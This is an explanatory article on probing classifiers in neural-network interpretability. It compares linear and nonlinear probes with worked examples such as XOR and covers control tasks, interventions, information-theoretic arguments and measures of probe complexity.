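# Linear and nonlinear probes: how expressive a probe should be

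## Probes, activations and the question of how expressive a probe should be

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what those activations encode. For example, they might train a probe to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about grammar. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used methods for studying the internals of neural networks in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

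Probes differ in expressiveness, the range of functions they can learn. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the network's activations, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also combine them nonlinearly. A simple probe can miss information that the activations contain. A powerful one can learn the task from its own training examples, and its success then reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's.

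### Training a probe

A neural network processes an input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set during training, and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for a particular input is a vector called the layer's activation (or "representation" in many papers), written h below. A language model computes one such vector per layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. No designer decides what the coordinates of h stand for, so finding out what h contains requires an indirect method.

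Belinkov (2021) breaks a probing experiment into its parts in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. The researcher starts with a model already trained on one dataset to do some task, freezes its weights, and runs it on a second dataset whose inputs are labelled for the property in question. For each input, the researcher stores the label and the activation at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a classifier, the probe, to map activations to labels, adjusting only the probe's own parameters, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. In Belinkov's example, the original model judges the sentiment of a text, while the probe predicts parts of speech, which the model was not trained to output. The probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the model and both datasets, so it is hard to tell whether a figure such as 87.8 per cent is high or low on its own.

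A linear probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where the matrix W has one row of weights per class and b holds one constant per class. Each class thus gets a score that is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two classes, the boundary between them is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three.

An MLP probe has at least one hidden layer in between. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the version with one hidden layer as

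softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

leaving out the constants for brevity. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. That small step matters a great deal, because without it the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. With it, the boundary can bend, and the more hidden units the probe has (Hewitt and Liang start from 1,000), the more intricately.

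Researchers often train both linear and nonlinear probes and compare them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this at each layer of modern language models, with probes that predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The comparison is meant to show whether the model encodes a property linearly or nonlinearly, but that inference requires care.

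### Why Alain and Bengio chose linear classifiers

Belinkov traces the earliest studies of this kind to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and argued explicitly for keeping the probe linear.

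The argument starts from a failure of information theory. The conditional entropy H[Y|A] measures how much uncertainty about a label Y remains for someone who knows A. Since each layer computes its activation from the layer before, no layer can contain more information about the label than the raw input X does:

H[Y|X] ≤ H[Y|A₁] ≤ H[Y|A₂] ≤ …

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the activations of successive layers. By this measure, depth can only do harm. Alain and Bengio illustrate what the measure leaves out with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file as raw hexadecimal code. The printout lacks nothing, but nobody could recognise the lion in it in time to run.

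On this account, the layers improve the form of the information. A standard classification network ends in a linear classifier, and the earlier layers serve to put the data into a form that this classifier can handle. Alain and Bengio therefore replaced the entropy notion of information with "immediate suitability for a linear classifier", and measured it by fitting the best linear classifier they could at every layer.

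Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Fitting one is a convex optimization problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum, and a high error reflects the layer rather than an unlucky training run. Multilayer probes lack this property. Several people had suggested using them, but Alain and Bengio replied that it was "premature" to start.

Their experiments gave the measure some credibility. The probe's error fell at almost every successive layer in a small network trained on handwritten digits, and it also declined smoothly with depth in Inception v3, a much larger image classifier. Another network was deliberately made too deep, with 128 layers and a shortcut from the input to layer 64. It learned to classify, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the layers the shortcut bypassed, a fault that could not be seen from the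 training loss.

### Decodable, linearly accessible, used

Belinkov complains that probing papers speak of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining the words. Behind them lie three separate questions.

One question is whether a property is decodable, meaning that some probe in a stated family can recover it from the activations. If the family has no limits, a positive answer is easy to get. Hewitt and Liang point out that when the activations losslessly encode the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them, because anything computable from the input is also computable from the activations. A negative answer is no easier to interpret, since low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or, as Barez and colleagues note, that the probe was not expressive enough to find it.

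A narrower question is whether the property is linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe can decode it. Alain and Bengio designed their method to answer this question. The answer depends on the geometry of the activations as well as the information they contain.

Finding a property with a probe does not show that the model uses it, meaning that the property plays a causal part in producing the model's output. The original model and the probe are trained separately, and nothing in the procedure connects what the probe finds to what the model does with it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting activations. Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *Mechanistic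 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which the category of a seen object could be decoded from signals across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

A linear probe can easily find a direction that later layers ignore, so decoding a feature linearly does not show that the network uses it. Early probing researchers sometimes treated linear probes as a guide to what the network uses, because they thought more complex probes were more likely to pick up unused features. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity "readable" if a linear probe decodes it above chance, and "causal" only if an edit along the probe's direction shifts the model's answer more than matched control edits do.

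### Two features and their XOR

A very small example shows how the choice of probe can decide the result. Suppose a layer stores two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1, along separate perpendicular directions u and v of length one:

h = a·u + b·v

A linear probe recovers a perfectly with u as its weights, and b with v. Now let the label be "a equals b". This is the exclusive or (XOR) problem with the answers swapped, since XOR is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

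The activations form the four corners of a square, and the corners with the same label lie diagonally opposite each other. No straight line separates them. To see why, write the score of a linear probe as w₁a + w₂b + c, where a positive score means "equal". The two "equal" corners require w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two "unequal" corners require w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to c < 0. Both cannot hold, so three corners out of four is the best a line can do. The product ab settles the label at once, and an MLP probe with two hidden units reproduces it exactly:

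| a | b | a equals b? | Linear score: a + b − 1 | MLP score: ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 | ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −3 (wrong) | +1 | +1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the linear probe reaches at most 75 per cent accuracy and the MLP probe reaches 100. The network only stored a and b, and the MLP probe did the multiplication, but a researcher who saw only the two accuracies might conclude that the network encodes agreement between a and b in nonlinear form. Still, h completely determines the label, so it would be odd to say that the information is missing. The accuracy is the same whether we say that the network encoded the label or that the probe computed it, and the arguments for simple and for powerful probes are largely about which description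 should count.

Compare a network that has done the multiplication itself and stores the result along a third direction t:

h = a·u + b·v + ab·t

A linear probe with weights t is always correct here. Linear probes are attractive because their results on the XOR target distinguish the two networks. They succeed with the second network and fail with the first, whereas the MLP probe is perfectly accurate with both.

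In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) gave a real language model, LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and did or did not contain the word "not". Linear probes recovered the XOR of those two features almost perfectly, though the model had no evident reason to compute it. The finding may not hold everywhere. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, with product reviews, tentatively reported over 90 per cent accuracy on the single features but at most 75 per cent on the XOR, which is the best a line can do on the four corners of a square. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a partial explanation from a toy network in which both a single feature and an XOR were linearly decodable. The XOR was less accessible because it needed much larger probe weights, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on large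 weights would tend to favour the single feature.

The definition of the label matters as much as the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute over whether a network trained on the board game Othello stores the board linearly. The answer changed when researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

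### Baselines, control tasks and interventions

Researchers have three standard ways of finding out how much of a probe's success belongs to the network.

A random-initialization baseline is the same probe trained on a network of the same architecture whose weights still have their random starting values. Any accuracy the probe reaches there does not come from what the network learned. That accuracy can be surprisingly high. In Alain and Bengio's digit classifier, before the network was trained, the probes' test error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the random layers. Marks ran a similar check by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could still tell "Alice" from "Bob", but they no longer beat 75 per cent on the XOR, which suggests that the original result depended on something the model had learned.

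A control task changes the labels but not the network. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part-of-speech tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the tag for each word. On the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on the random tags, and an MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the task is unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but its control tag never varies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to positions instead of words. It gives each position in a model's written-out reasoning a fixed random label, to check whether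 a probe has merely learned where in the chain an activation comes from.

Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher needs an intervention, which means changing the activations while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher takes the weight vector w of a linear probe and removes the part of h that lies along it, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes their finding as showing that a property's probing accuracy need not correlate with its importance to the task. An unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

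An intervention can also distinguish the two networks in the XOR example. Suppose both output whether a and b agree. In the network that stores only a and b, reversing the component of h along v flips the output, because later layers still have to compare a and b. If the later layers of the other network rely on the stored product, the same edit leaves the output unchanged, and the output flips only when the researcher reverses the component along t.

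## Arguments for simple probes and for powerful ones

Researchers who favour linear probes and those who favour powerful ones mostly agree about what each kind can compute, but they disagree about what a probing experiment should measure. Those who favour linear probes want to know what a network has already computed by a given layer, while those who favour powerful probes want to know how much information its activations contain about a label.

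### The case for simplicity

The main worry about powerful probes, which Hewitt and Liang raise, is that when a probe succeeds, it may be unclear whether the activations encode linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task."

Suppose a network like those in the XOR example stores a and b at layer 3 and adds their product at layer 6. A linear probe for agreement first succeeds at layer 6, but an MLP probe succeeds at layer 3. A researcher looking for the layer where the network compares the two features would therefore get the right answer from the linear probe and an answer three layers too early from the MLP probe.

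A probe can also memorize its training labels. Most words nearly always take the same part of speech, so a probe that recognizes a word can predict its usual tag. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, note that classifiers with enough training examples often do better on random word vectors than on a trained network's activations. Linear probes also memorize, as Hewitt and Liang's control task showed, but less than more powerful probes do.

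A researcher can also use a linear probe's weights to edit activations. Adding αw to an activation, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's score by α‖w‖² whatever the activation was. With an MLP probe, the direction that raises the score fastest depends on the activation, so the researcher has to recompute it for each input. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known edit along a fixed direction, in which Templeton and colleagues found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and turned the model's text towards the bridge by strengthening it. Templeton's group found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, which searches for directions without labels, but a linear probe's weights can be used for the same kind of edit.

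### What the next layer can read

Another argument for linear probes is that they approximate what the rest of the network can easily use. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention, which moves information between tokens, uses a pair of matrices (the OV circuit) to determine what one position passes to another. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a feature lies along a direction, any of these matrices can extract it in one step, whereas a feature in nonlinear form needs further computation first.

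Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the OV circuit and the unembedding act on it as linear maps, and that the same weights serve every token position. They call a feature "communicable" if it takes the same value in more than one context and a linear readout recovers that value in all of them. For the unembedding matrix U, some fixed vector φ must satisfy

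φᵀU h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where f(c) is the feature's value and g turns it into a number. The theorem concludes that the part of h that carries the feature lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. To see why, set w = Uᵀφ. Then w·h(c) depends only on the feature's value, so two contexts that share the value can differ only at right angles to w.

But w is already a linear probe. The definition of "communicable" assumes linear decodability, so the theorem describes the features that linear probes can find and doesn't establish how many of a network's features are linearly decodable. The assumptions also ignore the nonlinear normalization that standard transformers apply before these maps. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features acting through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which positions attention draws from, may behave differently. Lee and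 colleagues point out that earlier proofs of linear structure cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, so they can't justify claims about the middle layers.

The comparison with the next layer is also limited, because a transformer layer normally contains an MLP with its own hidden layer, and that MLP can compute an XOR as readily as an MLP probe can. A feature that a linear probe misses may therefore become usable after only one more layer.

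The experiments in the same paper are more informative than the theorem. In one, Saurez and colleagues took the activation for a word such as "France", subtracted the average activation over all the country names, and used the result as the weights of a probe. They then assigned phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the country whose probe gave the highest score. These probes aren't trained on labelled examples, so they can't have learned the task from them. In LLaMA3-8B the method reached 83 per cent accuracy on five countries and 84 per cent on six classes of animal, but only 52 per cent on six emotions. In the much smaller GPT2-Small it reached 25 per cent on the animals, where guessing would get about 17 per cent. Each figure comes from the best of the model's attention heads, which makes the method look better than it is.

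In another experiment they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. The network reached about 95 per cent validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. With some random seeds the network arranged its number embeddings in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. The result supports the idea that a linear output pushes a network towards linear features, at least on this one small task. It also shows that a linear probe can miss most of the information a network uses to produce its answers.

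### The case for power

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that one should always choose the probe that performs best, however complex it is. The argument treats probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees anything, in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor who sees the activation. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because the true probabilities p of the labels are unknown. A probe supplies its own probabilities q instead. Its average loss, the cross-entropy, is the mean of −log₂ q for the correct label, and it splits into two parts:

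cross-entropy = H(T|R) + average KL divergence of q from p

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The probe's loss can therefore overstate the remaining uncertainty but not understate it, which gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

If four tags are equally common, H(T) = 2.0 bits. A linear probe with a loss of 0.7 bits then shows that the activations contain at least 1.3 bits about the tag. An MLP probe with a loss of 0.4 bits on the same activations raises this lower bound to 1.6 bits. If the true uncertainty about the tag given the activations were 0.3 bits, the linear probe's own shortcomings would account for 0.4 bits of its loss and the MLP probe's for 0.1 bits.

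On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question is a false dichotomy. No probe can do better on average than the activations allow, so whatever it learns to predict was predictable from them. This holds only for loss measured on fresh examples, since a probe can drive its training loss to zero by memorizing the training set. Memorizing which tag goes with which word, however, carries over to new sentences, and *Information-Theoretic Probing* defends it as a normal part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) accepts the framework but recommends using a randomized control to choose probes, rather than cross-entropy alone.

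The bound is less useful for comparing networks, as the experiments in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* show. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT is a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. The probe's loss on BERT's activations was 0.23 bits, so they contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. The loss was 0.39 bits on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector.

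In Basque the order was reversed, with losses of 0.36 for BERT and 0.29 for fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. Yet if BERT's vector identifies the word, it must contain at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. The probe on BERT must therefore have ended further above its lowest possible loss. The difference between two lower bounds on information is not itself a bound, and with limited training data even a powerful probe may leave much of the information unextracted.

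### Is the information always there?

Followed to its end, the information-theoretic argument undermines the question it set out to answer. Alain and Bengio had already relied on the data-processing inequality, by which no layer can contain more information about a label than the input does. *Information-Theoretic Probing* adds the assumption that no two sentences or positions ever produce the same vector. In that case one could in principle recover the sentence S from BERT's activations, so they can't contain less either:

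I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S))

A perfect probe would thus measure how well sentences determine tags, which is a fact about language, not about BERT. The paper accepts this and calls the search for syntax in the activations "nonsensical" under its own definition. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) agrees that accuracy alone reveals nothing about the activations, and proposes weighing it against the probe's complexity.

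The assumption has held up well for whole prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the kind that predict text from left to right. Their proof relies on the fact that activations depend smoothly on the network's weights. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that give both the same last-token activation either include every possible setting or have zero volume in the space of settings. A single setting that gives them different activations rules out the first case. Random starting weights then avoid the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

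To check this on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting them as the same. They also built an algorithm that recovers text from the activations at every position of one layer. At each position, it runs the network on candidate tokens until the result matches the given activation, then moves to the next. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. This decoder contains the entire network that produced the activations, so it is far more powerful than any ordinary probe.

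Different prompts can end up with identical activations if the activations are rounded coarsely. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical last-token activations in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. It reports a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

A bigger exception is that in a decoder-only model, the activation at a single position can lack information about properties that depend on later words. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that this activation depends only on the tokens up to that position. The first word of "love is blind" therefore gets the same activation as the first word of "love thy neighbour", although it is a noun in one and a verb in the other, and no probe can distinguish the two from that activation alone. The assumption as written was about BERT, which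 processes the whole sentence at once and which the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover.

Their theorem also holds for a network with random weights. An untrained transformer preserves the information in its prompts just as a trained one does, so measuring the total amount of information can't show what the model learned in training.

### Networks are not trained for linear probes

If the information is nearly always there, its form matters more than its presence. *Information-Theoretic Probing* ends by calling for a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction". Saphra and Lopez had already objected to using linear probes as that measure. They argue that networks are not generally trained to make a property linearly separable in their middle layers, so a linear probe's failure should not count as evidence that the network failed to encode the property. The network that learned division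 with an MLP output is a clear example.

The right probe may need inputs that an ordinary probe lacks. Saphra and Lopez consider a recurrent network, which processes each word together with a memory of the words before it. Its embedding layer might store a tag in a form that the next layer can decode only with that memory. A probe given only the embedding would fail, but a probe on the next layer would succeed, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the tag depends on context.

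Saphra and Lopez don't recommend complex probes either. They argue that a probe's accuracy depends partly on its architecture, so it neither cleanly measures information nor describes the activations' structure. In their tests, a nonlinear classifier gave fairly stable results throughout a language model's training, although the model's activations changed substantially. They preferred to measure how closely the activations correlate with those of a separate network trained to predict the tags.

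Their objection applies only when a linear probe fails. Training may not push a network to make a property linearly accessible, but if a linear probe can predict the property on new data, the property is linearly accessible in the activations.

### Information usable by a stated family

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the observer's limits part of the definition of information. Let V be a probe family. Written for a label T and an activation R, their definitions are:

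H_V(T|R) = the lowest average loss that probes in V can approach when they see R

H_V(T|∅) = the lowest average loss that they can approach when they see nothing

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|R)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information, written I_V. The family V must include probes that ignore the activation, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. For numerical labels and a suitable linear family, I_V is the variance that a linear regression explains.

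In the example with 2.0 bits of entropy, suppose that 0.7 and 0.4 bits are the lowest losses the linear and MLP families can reach. Then 1.3 and 1.6 bits are the exact values of two different quantities rather than two bounds on the same one, so both figures are right.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, it contains as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with ordinary abilities can get almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. The layers of a network can likewise make information usable by a linear probe, and Alain and Bengio wanted their measure to capture this effect.

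The XOR example shows this in numbers. With four equally common combinations of a and b, the usable information about whether they agree is:

| Activation | Linear probes | MLP probes | All functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a·u + b·v | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a·u + b·v + ab·t | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The usable information is zero even though a linear probe can classify three of the four corners correctly, because it depends on the probabilities the probe assigns, not on its accuracy. The score a + b − 1, for example, is right by a margin of 1 at three corners and wrong by a margin of 3 at the fourth. Counting wrong margins as negative, these add up to zero, as they do for every linear score on this problem. Log loss rises at least as much for a wrong margin as it falls for an equal right one, so no linear probe can do better than guessing 50 per cent at every corner.

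Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an estimate from a finite sample can be from the true value if the log-probabilities stay within fixed bounds. For typical families, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, and the limit is looser for richer families. A more powerful family can use more information, but measuring how much takes more data.

A finding of zero usable information applies only to the family of probes for which it was measured. Xu and colleagues tested methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a set of features by training them against a neural network that tries to predict it. On three datasets, the methods worked against the family of networks used in training, but other families could still extract the attribute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)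 similarly notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may hold a great deal of total information but little that a given family can use.

The definition leaves open which family of probes to choose. A researcher studying what an attention head can copy in one step has a reason to choose linear maps. One studying what a whole transformer layer could compute has a reason to include MLPs, and one checking whether an attribute is safely hidden should try the strongest probes available.

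Researchers who test a network by intervening on it must still choose how powerful a function to allow. In causal abstraction, they match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then change those states to test the match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching function can be arbitrarily powerful, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear functions, but that choice relies on an assumption about how the network encodes information, and the intervention alone cannot show that the assumption is true.

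## How the complexity of a probe is measured

Besides choosing between a linear map and an MLP, researchers can adjust a probe's complexity by restricting a linear probe further, shrinking an MLP's hidden layer, or training either on fewer examples. To compare the results, they need a numerical measure of complexity. Different researchers count the probe's weights, the examples it needs, or the random labels it can memorize.

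### Rank

The rank of a linear probe's weight matrix W is the number of independent directions along which the activation can affect the scores. A probe that assigns 45 part-of-speech tags to activations with 1,024 coordinates has a matrix with 45 rows and 1,024 columns, so its rank is at most 45. To hold the rank down to r, Hewitt and Liang write W as the product of two thin matrices:

W = LR

To limit the rank of a linear probe, its 45 × 1,024 weight matrix can be written as a product LR. R has r rows and 1,024 columns, and reduces the activation to r numbers. L has 45 rows and r columns, and computes all 45 scores from those numbers. Training adjusts only L and R, so the rank of their product can't exceed r. Setting r = 10 also cuts the number of weights from 46,080 to 10,690.

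Rank is a sensible measure of whether a property takes up a few directions or many. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no label, because the softmax then depends only on the difference between two scores. That difference is a single weighted sum, so a matrix of rank 1 can do anything that a matrix of rank 2 can. A direction with a tiny effect also adds as much to the rank as one that decides nearly every case.

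### Nuclear norm

The singular values of W measure how strongly it stretches activations along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, and the nuclear norm, written ‖W‖\*, is their sum. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues add the norm to the training loss:

−Σ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*

The first term is the log loss over the training examples, and λ sets how strongly a larger norm is penalized. Unlike the rank, which can only be a whole number, the nuclear norm changes continuously with the weights, so training can lower it gradually.

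One can find the singular values of a two-by-two matrix by hand, because their product is the absolute value of the determinant and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries.

| Rows of W | Determinant | Sum of squared entries | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 0 | 16 | 4 and 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
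| (½, −½) and (−½, ½) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top matrix is simpler than the middle one by rank but twice as complex by nuclear norm. The middle and bottom matrices give exactly the same probabilities, because the two scores differ by h₁ − h₂ in both, yet the bottom one has half the rank and half the norm. Matrices that compute the same function can therefore differ on both measures, and training with the penalty favours the smallest of them.

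The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If a second network stores the same information in activations ten times as large, a probe with all its weights divided by ten produces the same scores. Its rank stays the same, but its nuclear norm falls to a tenth, from 2 to 0.2 for the matrix in the middle row. Comparing norms between layers or networks therefore means little unless the researcher first puts the activations on a common scale. Even within one layer, doubling W and the constants b makes the probe's probabilities more extreme without changing its decisions, so a large norm may reflect confidence as much as complexity.

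### Bits

Rank and nuclear norm apply to a single matrix, which makes them awkward for comparing probes of different kinds. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, instead count the bits needed to write down a probe's parameters. A parameter that lies between a and b and needs a precision of ε costs

log₂((b − a)/ε) bits

Storing weights between −4 and 4 at a precision of 1/16 takes 7 bits per weight, so a yes-or-no linear probe on 4,096 coordinates takes about 28,700 bits. The precision is largely arbitrary, and Cao and colleagues plot each MLP probe twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per parameter. Their own probes switch off parts of the network and need only one bit per switch. The total also depends on which parameters are counted. Both kinds of probe end in a trained classification layer, but the smallest total in the comparison, 72 bits, counts only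 the 72 switches, not that layer.

Description length replaces the fixed penalty per parameter with one that depends on the parameter's value. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice knows the activations and their labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice sends him the labels in as few bits as she can. She first sends a probe with parameters θ, then the extra information Bob needs to get every label right, for a total of −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits. Here m is the number of parameters, ε is the precision to which each is sent, and α is a prior, a probability distribution over parameters that the two agreed on beforehand. If the probe memorizes the labels, they take few bits to send, but the probe itself takes many. On ELMo's word embeddings, for example, an MLP probe predicted random tags with 96.3 per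 cent accuracy and real ones with 93.7 per cent, but the description took 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. (These figures come from a variational version of the code, which uses fewer bits for weights that needn't be exact.) The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 3 takes 6.5 bits more than a weight of 0, but with a standard deviation of 3 it takes only 0.7 bits more. Pimentel and colleagues object that one can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. Their own penalized loss has the same problem, because apart from a constant and the choice of units, it is a description length under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖\*), so choosing λ means choosing a prior.

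### The number of examples

Voita and Titov also describe a code that needs no prior over the weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends a small first batch of labels uncompressed, they both train the same probe on it, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the probe learns from few examples, Alice can compress the early batches more, which shortens the code. The code's total length is roughly the area under the curve of the probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples.

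Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length, the area under the curve of loss against number of training examples, depends on the size of the dataset. If no probe can predict the labels perfectly, each further example adds bits, so the total grows without limit, and the ranking of two layers can change with more data. For predicting parts of speech, description length ranked the lowest of ELMo's three layers best with 461 labelled examples and worst with 474,838.

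Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss ε instead. If L(n) is the expected loss on new examples after training on n, they define two measures:

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = the sum over all n of max(0, L(n) − ε)

Suppose the loss is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after one, two, three and four examples, and stays at 0.1 after that. For a target of 0.2, the sample complexity is 4 and the surplus is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3. Adding more data changes neither figure. On ELMo, with a target of 0.1, the estimated sample complexity was 237,967 for the middle layer and 474,838 for the top layer, while the lowest layer did not reach the target with the data available. With only 461 examples, no layer reached the target, so the method gave only lower bounds, even though one layer already had the shortest description length.

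The researcher still has to choose the target ε, and that choice can decide which representation scores better. Whitney and colleagues give an example in which the label is the parity of a hidden selection of bits, a larger version of XOR. One representation contains a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other contains the raw bits. With the faulty copy, a classifier reaches its best performance after very few examples. With d raw bits, a method that solves linear equations needs at least d examples but then makes no mistakes. The faulty copy therefore scores better only if ε is large enough to allow its errors.

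A linear probe given the raw bits could never learn the parity of two or more of them. Sample complexity therefore depends on the activations, the probe and the training procedure, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the learning algorithm.

### Memorizing random labels

Pimentel and colleagues also measure a probe's complexity by how much it can memorize. They shuffle the labels among the individual words of the training set, so that the activations no longer predict them, then train the probe and record its accuracy on the same set. This works for any kind of probe and requires no penalty or prior. In a second version, they also shuffle the words, so that the network no longer processes real sentences. If a probe memorizes more labels for real sentences than for scrambled ones, it is using regularities in the language even though the labels are random.

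The result depends on the size of the training set and on the activations. With few enough examples, almost any probe scores 100 per cent, and with very many, even a strong probe's score falls towards the share of the most common label. fastText gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, so no probe can give two occurrences of "run" different labels. The same MLP will therefore tend to look simpler on fastText than on BERT.

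In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Memorizing these labels therefore helps a probe on new sentences, which Hewitt and Liang use to score it. If the labels are instead shuffled word by word across the text, memorizing them doesn't help on new sentences, so only training accuracy can reveal memorization.

Hewitt and Liang subtract control accuracy from accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. For part-of-speech tagging on the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings, selectivity is 26.0 points for a linear probe and 4.5 for an MLP with one hidden layer, although both get about 97 per cent of the real tags right. Selectivity also depends on the activations. The linear probe's selectivity rises to 31.4 on the next layer up, and Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is harder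 to read from that layer.

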